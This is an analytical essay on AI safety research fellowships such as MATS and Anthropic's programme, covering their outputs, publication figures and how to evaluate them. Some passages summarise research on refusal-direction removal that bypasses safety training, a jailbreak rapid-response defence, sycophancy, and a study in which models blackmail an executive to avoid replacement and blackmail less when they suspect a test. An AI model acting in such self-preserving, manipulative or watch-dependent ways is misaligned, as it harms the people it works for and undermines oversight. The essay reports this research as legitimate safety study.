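A longer programme may work as well as an extension. The ten-week programme and its 2024 extension together lasted about six months, the same as Anthropic's original fellowship. Anthropic has since shortened its fellowship to four months and reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from it. In an earlier advertisement, Anthropic said that over 80% had produced papers. The drop does not necessarily mean that four months is too short, because the two figures may count different things and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

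MATS, by contrast, now offers extensions of up to a year and pays fellows $7,680 a month during them. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows in the stream with Anthropic mentors often receive funding to finish their projects after the main phase, and this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

### People who moved between programmes

Some fellows got extra time by joining a second programme. Arditi worked on refusal in SPAR and then at MATS. About a year after the refusal paper, he was a lead author of the persona vectors study at Anthropic. Both projects relied on a difference in means, so he had more than a year's practice with the central method when he began the persona vectors study.

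Nina Panickssery led the work on contrastive activation addition as a MATS fellow and then mentored Arditi and Obeso in SPAR. Arditi and colleagues credit her with first proposing to look for a refusal direction, and Arditi with discovering that removing a single direction is enough to bypass refusal. Panickssery later joined Anthropic, which named her as a possible mentor for its first fellows.

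Alex Cloud took a similar route. MATS lists his fellowship paper under its winter 2023–24 cohort, but Turner and Cloud place him in the summer 2024 cohort. The summer date is more likely to be right, since Cloud was describing his own fellowship. He co-mentored Turner's stream in the next round, then went to Anthropic and co-led the work on subliminal learning.

Cloud's MATS project was *gradient routing*, a way of controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the changes by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form:

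Δ*w* = −*η* *m*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*L*(*x*)

Δ*w* is the change in the weights, *η* is the learning rate and ∇*L*(*x*) is the gradient of the loss on example *x*. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the mask *m*(*x*). Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (2, 3) and the learning rate is 0.1. Ordinary training changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.3). With a mask of (0, 1), the change is (0, −0.3), so this example changes only the second weight.

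Gradient routing lets developers send all the examples about a dangerous subject to one part of a network, then later delete that part to remove much of what the model learned about the subject. Cloud and his co-authors showed that this removal was robust. They also used the method to keep different behaviours separate in a system trained by reinforcement learning. It worked even when they applied the masks to only some of the relevant data.

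Gradient routing and subliminal learning both concern how training on one example affects the rest of a model. Gradient routing is meant to confine the effect, while in subliminal learning it spreads to unrelated behaviour. Cloud had already spent months thinking about the kind of training step that the subliminal learning theorem describes, though this doesn't prove that one project led to the other.

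The gradient routing paper had only 20 citations by August 2026, according to MATS. A fellowship can therefore prepare someone to produce an influential result even if their first paper gets little attention. Another coauthor, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, also took a job at Anthropic, and several others from Turner's stream became Anthropic fellows.

Anthropic's headline results had four lead authors, and two of them, Cloud and Arditi, had been through MATS. Their careers are not typical of MATS alumni, many of whom went on to do less visible work. MATS surveyed 18 fellows about five months after the 2024 extension and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety and three had no job. One fellow had co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind the Neuronpedia website.

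### Follow-up by the authors and by others

Extra time lets authors develop their own findings, but a result can also grow because other people take it up. Both happened with emergent misalignment. The original team extended the work for its *Nature* paper and listed open problems for others to work on. The team itself, MATS fellows and researchers at Anthropic later worked on some of these problems.

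Much of the early follow-up still came from people close to the original group. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, yongzx names four follow-up studies from 2025. Current or former MATS fellows led three of them, and the fourth came from OpenAI. Citations from such a network count as influence, but they are weaker evidence that a result has convinced people outside it.

People with no formal connection also contributed. In the comments on the list of open problems, one person with a borrowed graphics processor predicted that higher-rank LoRA adapters would be more likely to learn only the narrow task. Later results were mixed. One study found less misalignment at higher ranks, but MATS fellows still produced misalignment by training all of a model's weights.

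Follow-up work on the refusal direction depended less on the original authors. Arditi moved on to other questions, while other groups tested the claim, found more directions and built defences. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, describes the original result as the basis for later attacks and defences, and notes that the first demonstration was in English. Other researchers had reason to continue this work because anyone with an open-weight chat model could try the method for a few dollars.

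## Does being hosted by a leading AI company explain how far a result travels?

A host company can quickly bring a result to journalists and use it in its own products. Being hosted by a company explains much less about how often other researchers build on the result, because several of the most influential findings had no such host.

No AI company ran the projects that produced the reversal curse, the refusal direction and emergent misalignment. The projects had some links to companies, since Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind and Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, but neither company presented the findings as its own research.

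### What Anthropic gives its fellows

Anthropic probably contributes most through its mentors. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released their open-source library for attribution graphs only two months after Anthropic published the method. According to Anthropic, their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had worked on the original method. Outsiders would have had to work from the published description. But some mentors work elsewhere, such as Owain Evans, who mentored the subliminal learning project with Anthropic's Sam Marks.

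Access to models and money seem to matter less, because fellows outside the company can now get much the same.

The effect of selection is harder to assess. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. But some of its most successful fellows had already been through MATS, so Anthropic was partly choosing people another programme had trained. It has not published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it turned down, which would help show how much the fellowship itself adds.

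### Publication and hiring figures

Anthropic gave different success rates in two calls for applicants, one with a January 2026 deadline and one from autumn 2026.

| | Call for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Call for the January 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows covered | Previous cohorts, number not given | More than 200 |
| Publication | Over 80% produced papers | Over 65% published work |
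| Jobs at Anthropic | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 35% joined |

The share of fellows who join may not have fallen, because some turn down offers. If 40% received an offer and seven in eight of those accepted, 35% would join.

The fall in publication is more likely to be real, because "published work" is a broader category than papers and should give a higher figure if nothing else changes. However, the 80% figure may come from an unusually good group. A later notice on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts".

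According to the latest figures, roughly 70 fellows have published nothing from their fellowship, and about as many have joined the company. The publication rate is no higher than in MATS's 2024 extension, although MATS had selected the extension fellows for a second stage.

### A jailbreak defence that Anthropic adopted

The best evidence for the value of a company host is a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no defence would stop every attack, and looked for ways to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. A language model writes many variations on each observed attack, and developers use these to train a classifier that screens users' prompts.

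Given one example of each kind of attack, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of modified attacks by a factor of more than 15. If 48% of attacks had succeeded before, at most 0.2% of similar ones and 3.2% of modified ones would succeed afterwards.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the rapid response paper and sets out a plan to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. The company says the research is an important part of why it believes such quick repairs are feasible.

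Anthropic goes further in its autumn 2026 call for applicants, crediting the method to "an Anthropic fellow" and describing the work as "a key component" of the ASL-3 deployment safeguards. The call does not name the fellow, but its description closely matches the paper by Alwin Peng and his colleagues. If this is the work described, MATS deserves much of the credit. Peng started the project at MATS, and the paper came out in November 2024, four months before Anthropic's first cohort was due to begin. MATS, Anthropic and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded the work.

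An independent group could have invented the rapid response method, but only Anthropic could build it into Claude's defences. Peng had joined Anthropic by the time the paper appeared, and he later mentored fellows there. He also co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor to the original classifiers that uses less compute. Hoagy Cunningham, its first author, had led the sparse autoencoder paper as a MATS fellow.

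### The sycophancy study

The 2023 sycophancy study was mostly company work, with only one MATS fellow among its 19 authors.

The researchers found that five leading AI assistants consistently showed sycophancy in four kinds of writing task. To find out why, they examined the human judgements that developers use to train assistants. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Developers also train *preference models* to predict these judgements. Both people and preference models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one, and adjusting answers to score higher with a preference model sometimes made them less truthful. The researchers therefore traced part of the problem to a standard training method.

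The sycophancy study is the most cited paper that MATS lists for winter 2022–23, though the one on contrastive activation addition is fairly close. Having a large company team may have helped the study spread, but its subject also mattered to anyone building a chatbot. The subject became more prominent in April 2025, when a training change made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it endorsed harmful behaviour.

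### The blackmail study

The study of agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own harms the organisation it works for, received much more publicity. Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4 had described a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down, and this detail attracted wide attention. Lynch, Wright and colleagues then tested 16 models from several companies. MATS and Anthropic each credit this project to their own fellows.

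In the main scenario of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, each model managed email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American interests. Emails showed that an executive planned to replace it that day with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Other emails ruled out gentler options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change his mind.

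In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96 times, GPT-4.1 80 times and GPT-4o 15 times. No model did so when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Instructions against blackmail, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, lowered Claude Opus 4's rate only to 37%.

The researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. The affair was also so prominent in the prompt that models may have assumed they were supposed to use it. In another test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests a more realistic scenario could produce more blackmail, although a model's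 stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Fortune (2025) covered the study and included the caveat about forced choices. The earlier publicity about Claude had given journalists a reason to be interested, an advantage few independent projects could have expected.

Anthropic could also act on the finding. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include ethical reasoning lowered it to 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test.

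That success covers a narrow set of situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models from several companies still misbehaved in other simulations. Anthropic had released the code for the original experiments, so anyone could repeat them, but outsiders could not change how the company trains Claude.

### Press coverage and citations

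Anthropic announced persona vectors on 1 August 2025, and InfoQ (2025) covered them the same month. Other technology sites covered them too, including VentureBeat in *New persona vectors from Anthropic* and The Decoder in *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*. Both headlines name the company, although VentureBeat also credits the fellowship. The study's researchers came from Anthropic, two universities and two AI safety organisations, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*.

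Much of this coverage repeated the announcement. InfoQ quoted its account of what happens when researchers add the "evil" vector, and The Decoder used its vaccine comparison. These articles show how many people a company can reach, but they are not evidence that anyone checked the results.

MATS gives no citation count for persona vectors, which rules out a direct comparison with the reversal curse or the refusal direction. Other signs suggest that researchers took the work seriously. Zeng and colleagues extended it to many more traits almost a year later, and Lambert teaches the method in his course on training language models. Several groups ran their own experiments on preventative steering and reported its weaknesses. Publicity may have brought the method to their attention, but they would have had little reason to spend months on it unless it seemed useful.

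Results without a company host can also attract press coverage. Quanta Magazine published a long article on the emergent misalignment paper, which had a surprising result and alarming quotations. The blackmail study had both too, so its coverage was not due to Anthropic's name alone.

### Company projects that drew less attention

Anthropic advertises its successes, so its less noticed projects are hard to find. MATS's lists provide a partial test because they include papers that fellows wrote with Anthropic's Ethan Perez. Of these, the papers from the summer 2023 and 2024 cohorts had far fewer citations than the refusal paper, except for the sycophancy and debate papers. A mentor at Anthropic evidently does not guarantee many citations. But Anthropic may not have promoted these papers, so this comparison does not test the effect of its publicity.

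The record for Anthropic's own fellows is even less clear. In one project, fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts, which are programs that handle payments automatically. Anthropic features this work in both calls for applicants. MATS lists no citations for it, but it also lists none for the study of inductive backdoors, which came out at about the same time, so MATS probably had not updated its counts.

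Results from another company's fellowship would help separate the effect of being hosted by an AI company from effects specific to Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) has started a pilot fellowship for outside researchers, but it runs until February 2027.

### Image and recruitment

Some critics accuse company fellowships of *safetywashing*, which means presenting research as more useful for safety than it is. In an August 2025 online discussion of Anthropic's programme, one critic objected that two of the six papers from the latest round were not mainly about safety. One paper showed that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The other described a way to train models without human labels, which could simply make them more capable. Another critic compared safety researchers at AI companies to scientists at a tobacco firm, because an employer's interests can bias the work of even sincere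 researchers.

Defenders replied that research often leads somewhere unexpected, and that fellows should not have to hide an interesting result just because it turned out not to concern safety. They considered most of the six papers to be safety research and vouched for the mentors' motives. This is a good answer to an accusation of deliberate deception but a weaker one to the tobacco comparison, which does not depend on anyone having bad motives.

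The blackmail study is some evidence against the charge, because Anthropic published a test in which its own model tied for the highest rate of blackmail. But the study also showed that competitors' models had the same problem, and a company can improve its image by being open about its faults.

Anthropic openly uses the fellowship to recruit. One of its researchers wrote in 2025 that the fellowship was probably the company's main source of recruits for safety roles. In its call for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic sought people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic".

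The programme has also expanded beyond safety. Anthropic launched it to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", but the notice on the University of Chicago's page refers to "AI research and engineering talent". USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning, machine learning system performance, and economics and policy, as well as safety and security.

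Anthropic replies that the fellows in its 35% figure joined to work full time on AI safety, and that it has helped many more do safety work at other organisations. Separate tracks also make it easier for applicants to avoid work they do not regard as safety research. Recruitment need not make the research worse, since fellows who want a job have a strong reason to do good work. But they may be reluctant to question a mentor's choice of project, and published papers cannot show how often that happens.

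## What can success stories teach about designing a fellowship?

Success stories can suggest which features of a fellowship are worth testing, but they cannot show which matter, because projects that drew little notice may have had the same features. Comparing fellows with similar people who did not take part would give better evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published such a comparison. A study of a US medical research programme shows how they could do it.

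### How survivorship bias works

*Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing lessons from successes without looking at the failures that shared their features. Suppose a fellowship has run 100 projects, 90 of them with an experienced mentor. If 9 of those 90 became well known, and so did 1 of the other 10, the success rate is 10% with or without an experienced mentor. Someone who looked only at the 10 well-known projects would see that 9 had an experienced mentor, and might take that as a good reason to recruit experienced mentors.

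The comparison that matters is a ratio of two probabilities:

Ratio = *P*(feature | success) / *P*(feature | failure)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so knowing that a project had an experienced mentor does not change its odds of success. If only 27 of the 90 failed projects had an experienced mentor, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the success rate would be 25% with an experienced mentor (9 of 36) and under 2% without one (1 of 64). A list of famous papers gives only the numerator of the ratio. Even a high ratio would not prove that the feature caused the success, since experienced mentors may attract better fellows.

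MATS faced this problem when it set its stipend for winter 2023–24. It had asked former fellows for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come unpaid. MATS cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more fellows. But everyone who answered had accepted the old stipend, so the survey missed people who found it too low, as MATS acknowledged. It had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. To learn how many others there were, it would have had to survey people who considered applying but didn't.

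### Citations across whole cohorts

Looking at a whole cohort reduces the bias because it includes papers that few people noticed. The table uses the papers and citation counts that MATS lists for summer 2023 and winter 2023–24.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the cohort | 60 | 63 |
| Papers listed | 18 | 19 |
| Fellows credited on at least one paper | 26 | 32 |
| Total citations | 3,857 | 1,238 |
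| Share of citations held by the top three papers | 63% | 58% |
| Mean citations per paper | 214 | 65 |
| Median citations per paper | 56 | 20 |

In both cohorts, a few papers have most of the citations. The mean citation count for the summer cohort is almost four times the median, and the sparse autoencoder paper accounts for more than a quarter of the total. The most cited papers are also not always good examples of what fellows do. Representation engineering is second on the summer list, but fellows did not lead it.

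The lists leave out projects that never became papers. More than half of the summer fellows are not credited on any listed paper. Some may have published elsewhere, and others probably dropped their projects. Fellows seldom write publicly about abandoned projects, although Chen and Arditi did write up their unfinished search for misalignment features.

Mistakes in the lists also affect the medians. The winter list wrongly omits the refusal paper and includes the gradient routing paper, which probably belongs to the following summer. Replacing the gradient routing paper with the refusal paper would raise the winter median from 20 to 43. The summer median is more stable, since adding the missing paper on contrastive activation addition would raise it only from 56 to 60.

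MATS collected the counts on different dates between March and August 2026, and the summer papers have generally had longer to gain citations. The table is therefore poor evidence that the winter cohort did worse.

The lists are enough to estimate the ratio for a real feature, such as whether a paper studies existing language models. Eight of the nine most cited winter papers do, compared with two or three of the other ten, several of which are mainly mathematical. That gives a ratio between 3 and 4.5. All but one of the 18 summer papers are about language models, so the feature hardly separates the successful papers from the rest in that cohort.

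The winter ratio is still a weak argument for dropping theory. Far more researchers work on language models than on the mathematics of agents, so a paper on language models has more readers who might cite it. The choice of mentor doesn't explain much of the spread either, since papers from the same mentor differ so widely.

### Can programmes predict who will do well?

If applications showed who would do good research, a fellowship could improve by selecting its fellows better. The most detailed evidence on whether they do is in *MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis from May 2026. It includes information that would normally come from inside MATS, such as scores for about 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 cohort. But MATS has not publicly confirmed it, so it deserves little weight until someone establishes where it came from.

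The analysis *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers 55 to 67 fellows in each of three cohorts. Mentors had rated the fellows on subject knowledge, research, understanding of AI safety and commitment to its goals. The analysis concludes that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in these ratings, although its results for two of the three cohorts are above that figure.

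The lower figure may be right anyway, because a statistical model fitted to a small group also fits some of the noise. With *n* people and *k* unrelated predictors, a model will on average seem to explain this share of the variation:

*k* / (*n* − 1)

The model for the first cohort apparently used five predictors and 57 fellows. Five sets of random numbers would then explain 5/56 of the variance on average, or about 9%, slightly more than the 8% that the real predictors explained. The other two models seem to have used nine predictors. The standard correction for variance explained by chance lowers their results from 34% and 26% to about 23% and 12%.

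The coding test did no better. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between fellows' test scores and their mentors' ratings in the three cohorts (0 means no relationship).

According to MATS, 40% of accepted fellows in winter 2023–24 had a perfect score on the test, compared with 15% of applicants. The test cannot rank those fellows against each other, but it may still keep out people who would have struggled. To check, MATS would have to admit some applicants with low scores and see how they did.

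Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of success. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, so they may largely reflect one general impression. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a more objective outcome, whether fellows published after the program. Given a fellow who published and one who did not, its models score the first higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the models were tested on the same fellows used to build them, which inflates this figure.

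BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reached a similar conclusion about its own applicants. Its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that 28% of those rated "strong yes" became highly engaged in the course, compared with 30% of the others. BlueDot suspects that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier. Engaging in a course is very different from doing research, so this is only indirect evidence about fellowships.

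Mentors' forecasts could provide a better test. After MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, mentors judged that, of 56 fellows, 77% could write a top conference paper as first author, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16% could found a research organisation. If MATS kept the forecasts for each fellow, it could now compare them with what happened.

### What alumni surveys can show

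In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% (0.78 × 0.46), if none of those who did not reply were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside this range, but the survey is not enough to narrow it down.

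The survey also asked what would have happened without MATS, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. The combined figure doesn't show how many people were unsure. Even a confident answer is a guess, because nobody can observe the career they would otherwise have had.

The alumni valued their peers slightly more than their mentors. When asked about each part of the programme, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part or added a significant share of the value, and 72% said the same about mentorship. This is a reason to test whether larger cohorts or shared offices help, but it is not yet evidence that they lead to better research.

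Later surveys are harder to interpret. According to MATS, the two small surveys of the 2024 extension had response rates of 44% and 50%. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS said about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, but gave no method or response rate.

The unsigned analysis describes another alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, which received 123 replies. It gives no response rate, but MATS reported 446 fellows soon afterwards, so the rate would be about 28% if all of them received the survey. According to the analysis, the replies come mainly from engaged and successful alumni. Its summary ranks professional connections and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of MATS, but its table shows that more people chose skills than either of the other two.

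### A comparison with unsuccessful applicants

In 1953 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started the Associate Training Program, which brought recent medical graduates to its campus to do research under its scientists, usually for two or three years. During the Vietnam War the programme also counted as military service, so it attracted many doctors who might never have considered a research career.

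*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. All of them had passed a first screen and interviewed on campus, so both groups wanted to take part and looked promising on paper. The study was possible only because an archivist found the unsuccessful applicants' index cards in 2015, after people had assumed they were destroyed. The researchers then reconstructed the applicants' careers from public sources and lost track of only 13.

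The men who attended still had stronger records when they applied. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each applicant's probability of attending, *p*, from information such as his medical school, honours and earlier publications. They then gave each person a weight:

Weight = 1/*p* if he attended, or 1/(1 − *p*) if he did not

Suppose 8 of 10 applicants with earlier publications attended, so *p* is 0.8. Each of the eight who attended counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each of the two who didn't counts as 1/0.2 = 5, so attendees and non-attendees each stand for 10 people. Repeating this for applicants without publications gives the two groups the same mix of backgrounds. A second set of weights adjusted for people who left research early.

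The table shows the plain averages and the estimated effect after weighting.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points higher |
| Career publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | 64% more |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | Odds 1.77 times as high |

The last row counts people who won a Nobel Prize or one of several other major honours. The effects are large, but smaller than the unweighted averages suggest. Men who attended published more than twice as much as the others, and the weighting reduced that difference to 64%. A fellowship that compared its members with rejected applicants without such a correction could greatly overestimate its value.

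### How far the medical study can be trusted

Weighting corrects only for differences the researchers could measure. If the interviewers recognised talent that the records didn't show, part of the estimated effect is due to selection. Azoulay and colleagues give good reasons to think this part was small. People who chose the trainees remembered finding it extremely hard to tell the candidates apart. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his background in literature had helped him get in, because his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

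The estimated effect was also at least as large among applicants who had published nothing, for whom interviewers had little evidence of research ability. Men who stayed for three years published 106% more than those who did not attend, while men who stayed for two published 49% more. This comparison is weaker evidence, because NIH had two years to see who was good before anyone stayed longer.

The results may not carry over to AI safety fellowships. The NIH programme lasted much longer, the study covered only men, and the draft brought an unusual amount of talent to one place. Many of the men who did not attend learned to do research elsewhere, so the study measured the benefit of NIH over ordinary training, which is smaller than the benefit over no training.

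Azoulay and colleagues point to three features of the programme that others could copy: it took trainees early in their careers, had large cohorts and encouraged independence. These suggestions are plausible, but the study compared the whole programme with its alternatives, so it could not test each feature separately.

### What fellowships would need to record

MATS probably has much of the information needed for a similar study. If the unsigned analysis is right, about 600 people reached the final stage of selection for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 others.

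*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* and the related analyses suggest that mentors almost never ranked applicants who scored just high enough to reach the final stage. Those applicants rarely became fellows, so comparing them with the ones who just missed the cutoff would reveal little about the fellowship, even though the two groups should be very similar. The waiting list is a better source of comparisons because it contains people who nearly became fellows.

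One cohort would be too small to study headline results, because they are rare. Suppose 3% of people produced such a result with or without the fellowship. There would still be about a 15% chance (0.97⁶³) that none of 63 people on the waiting list did so. First papers and research jobs are more common, so studying them would take fewer cohorts.

A fellowship that wanted to run such a study would need to keep:

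- every application, including unsuccessful ones, with reviewers' scores, mentors' rankings and notes from interviews, which the NIH researchers did not have
- permission to follow unsuccessful applicants, and a record of any other programme they joined
- the later papers and jobs of both groups, from public sources where possible, so that the results do not depend on who answers a survey
- a list of all projects from the day they start, with the person who proposed the question, the mentor's forecast and the reason for stopping if the fellows gave up

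Any comparison of fellows with unsuccessful applicants depends partly on what those applicants did instead. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done without the programme, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% a technology job outside alignment, and 13% independent alignment research with a mentor. If many people on the waiting list found a similar fellowship, a small difference between them and the fellows could mean that both fellowships worked.

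Career records are easier to find now than they were for the NIH study. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, is using professional profiles to compare fellows with finalists in four US public-sector fellowships, for up to nine years after the programme. It measures how each group's careers change over time, which removes fixed differences between the groups.

To learn about design, a fellowship would also have to vary one feature at a time. For example, MATS could select fellows for its extension as usual, then use a lottery to decide who gets 6 months and who gets 12. If the longer extension produced little extra research, MATS could spend the money on more fellows instead.
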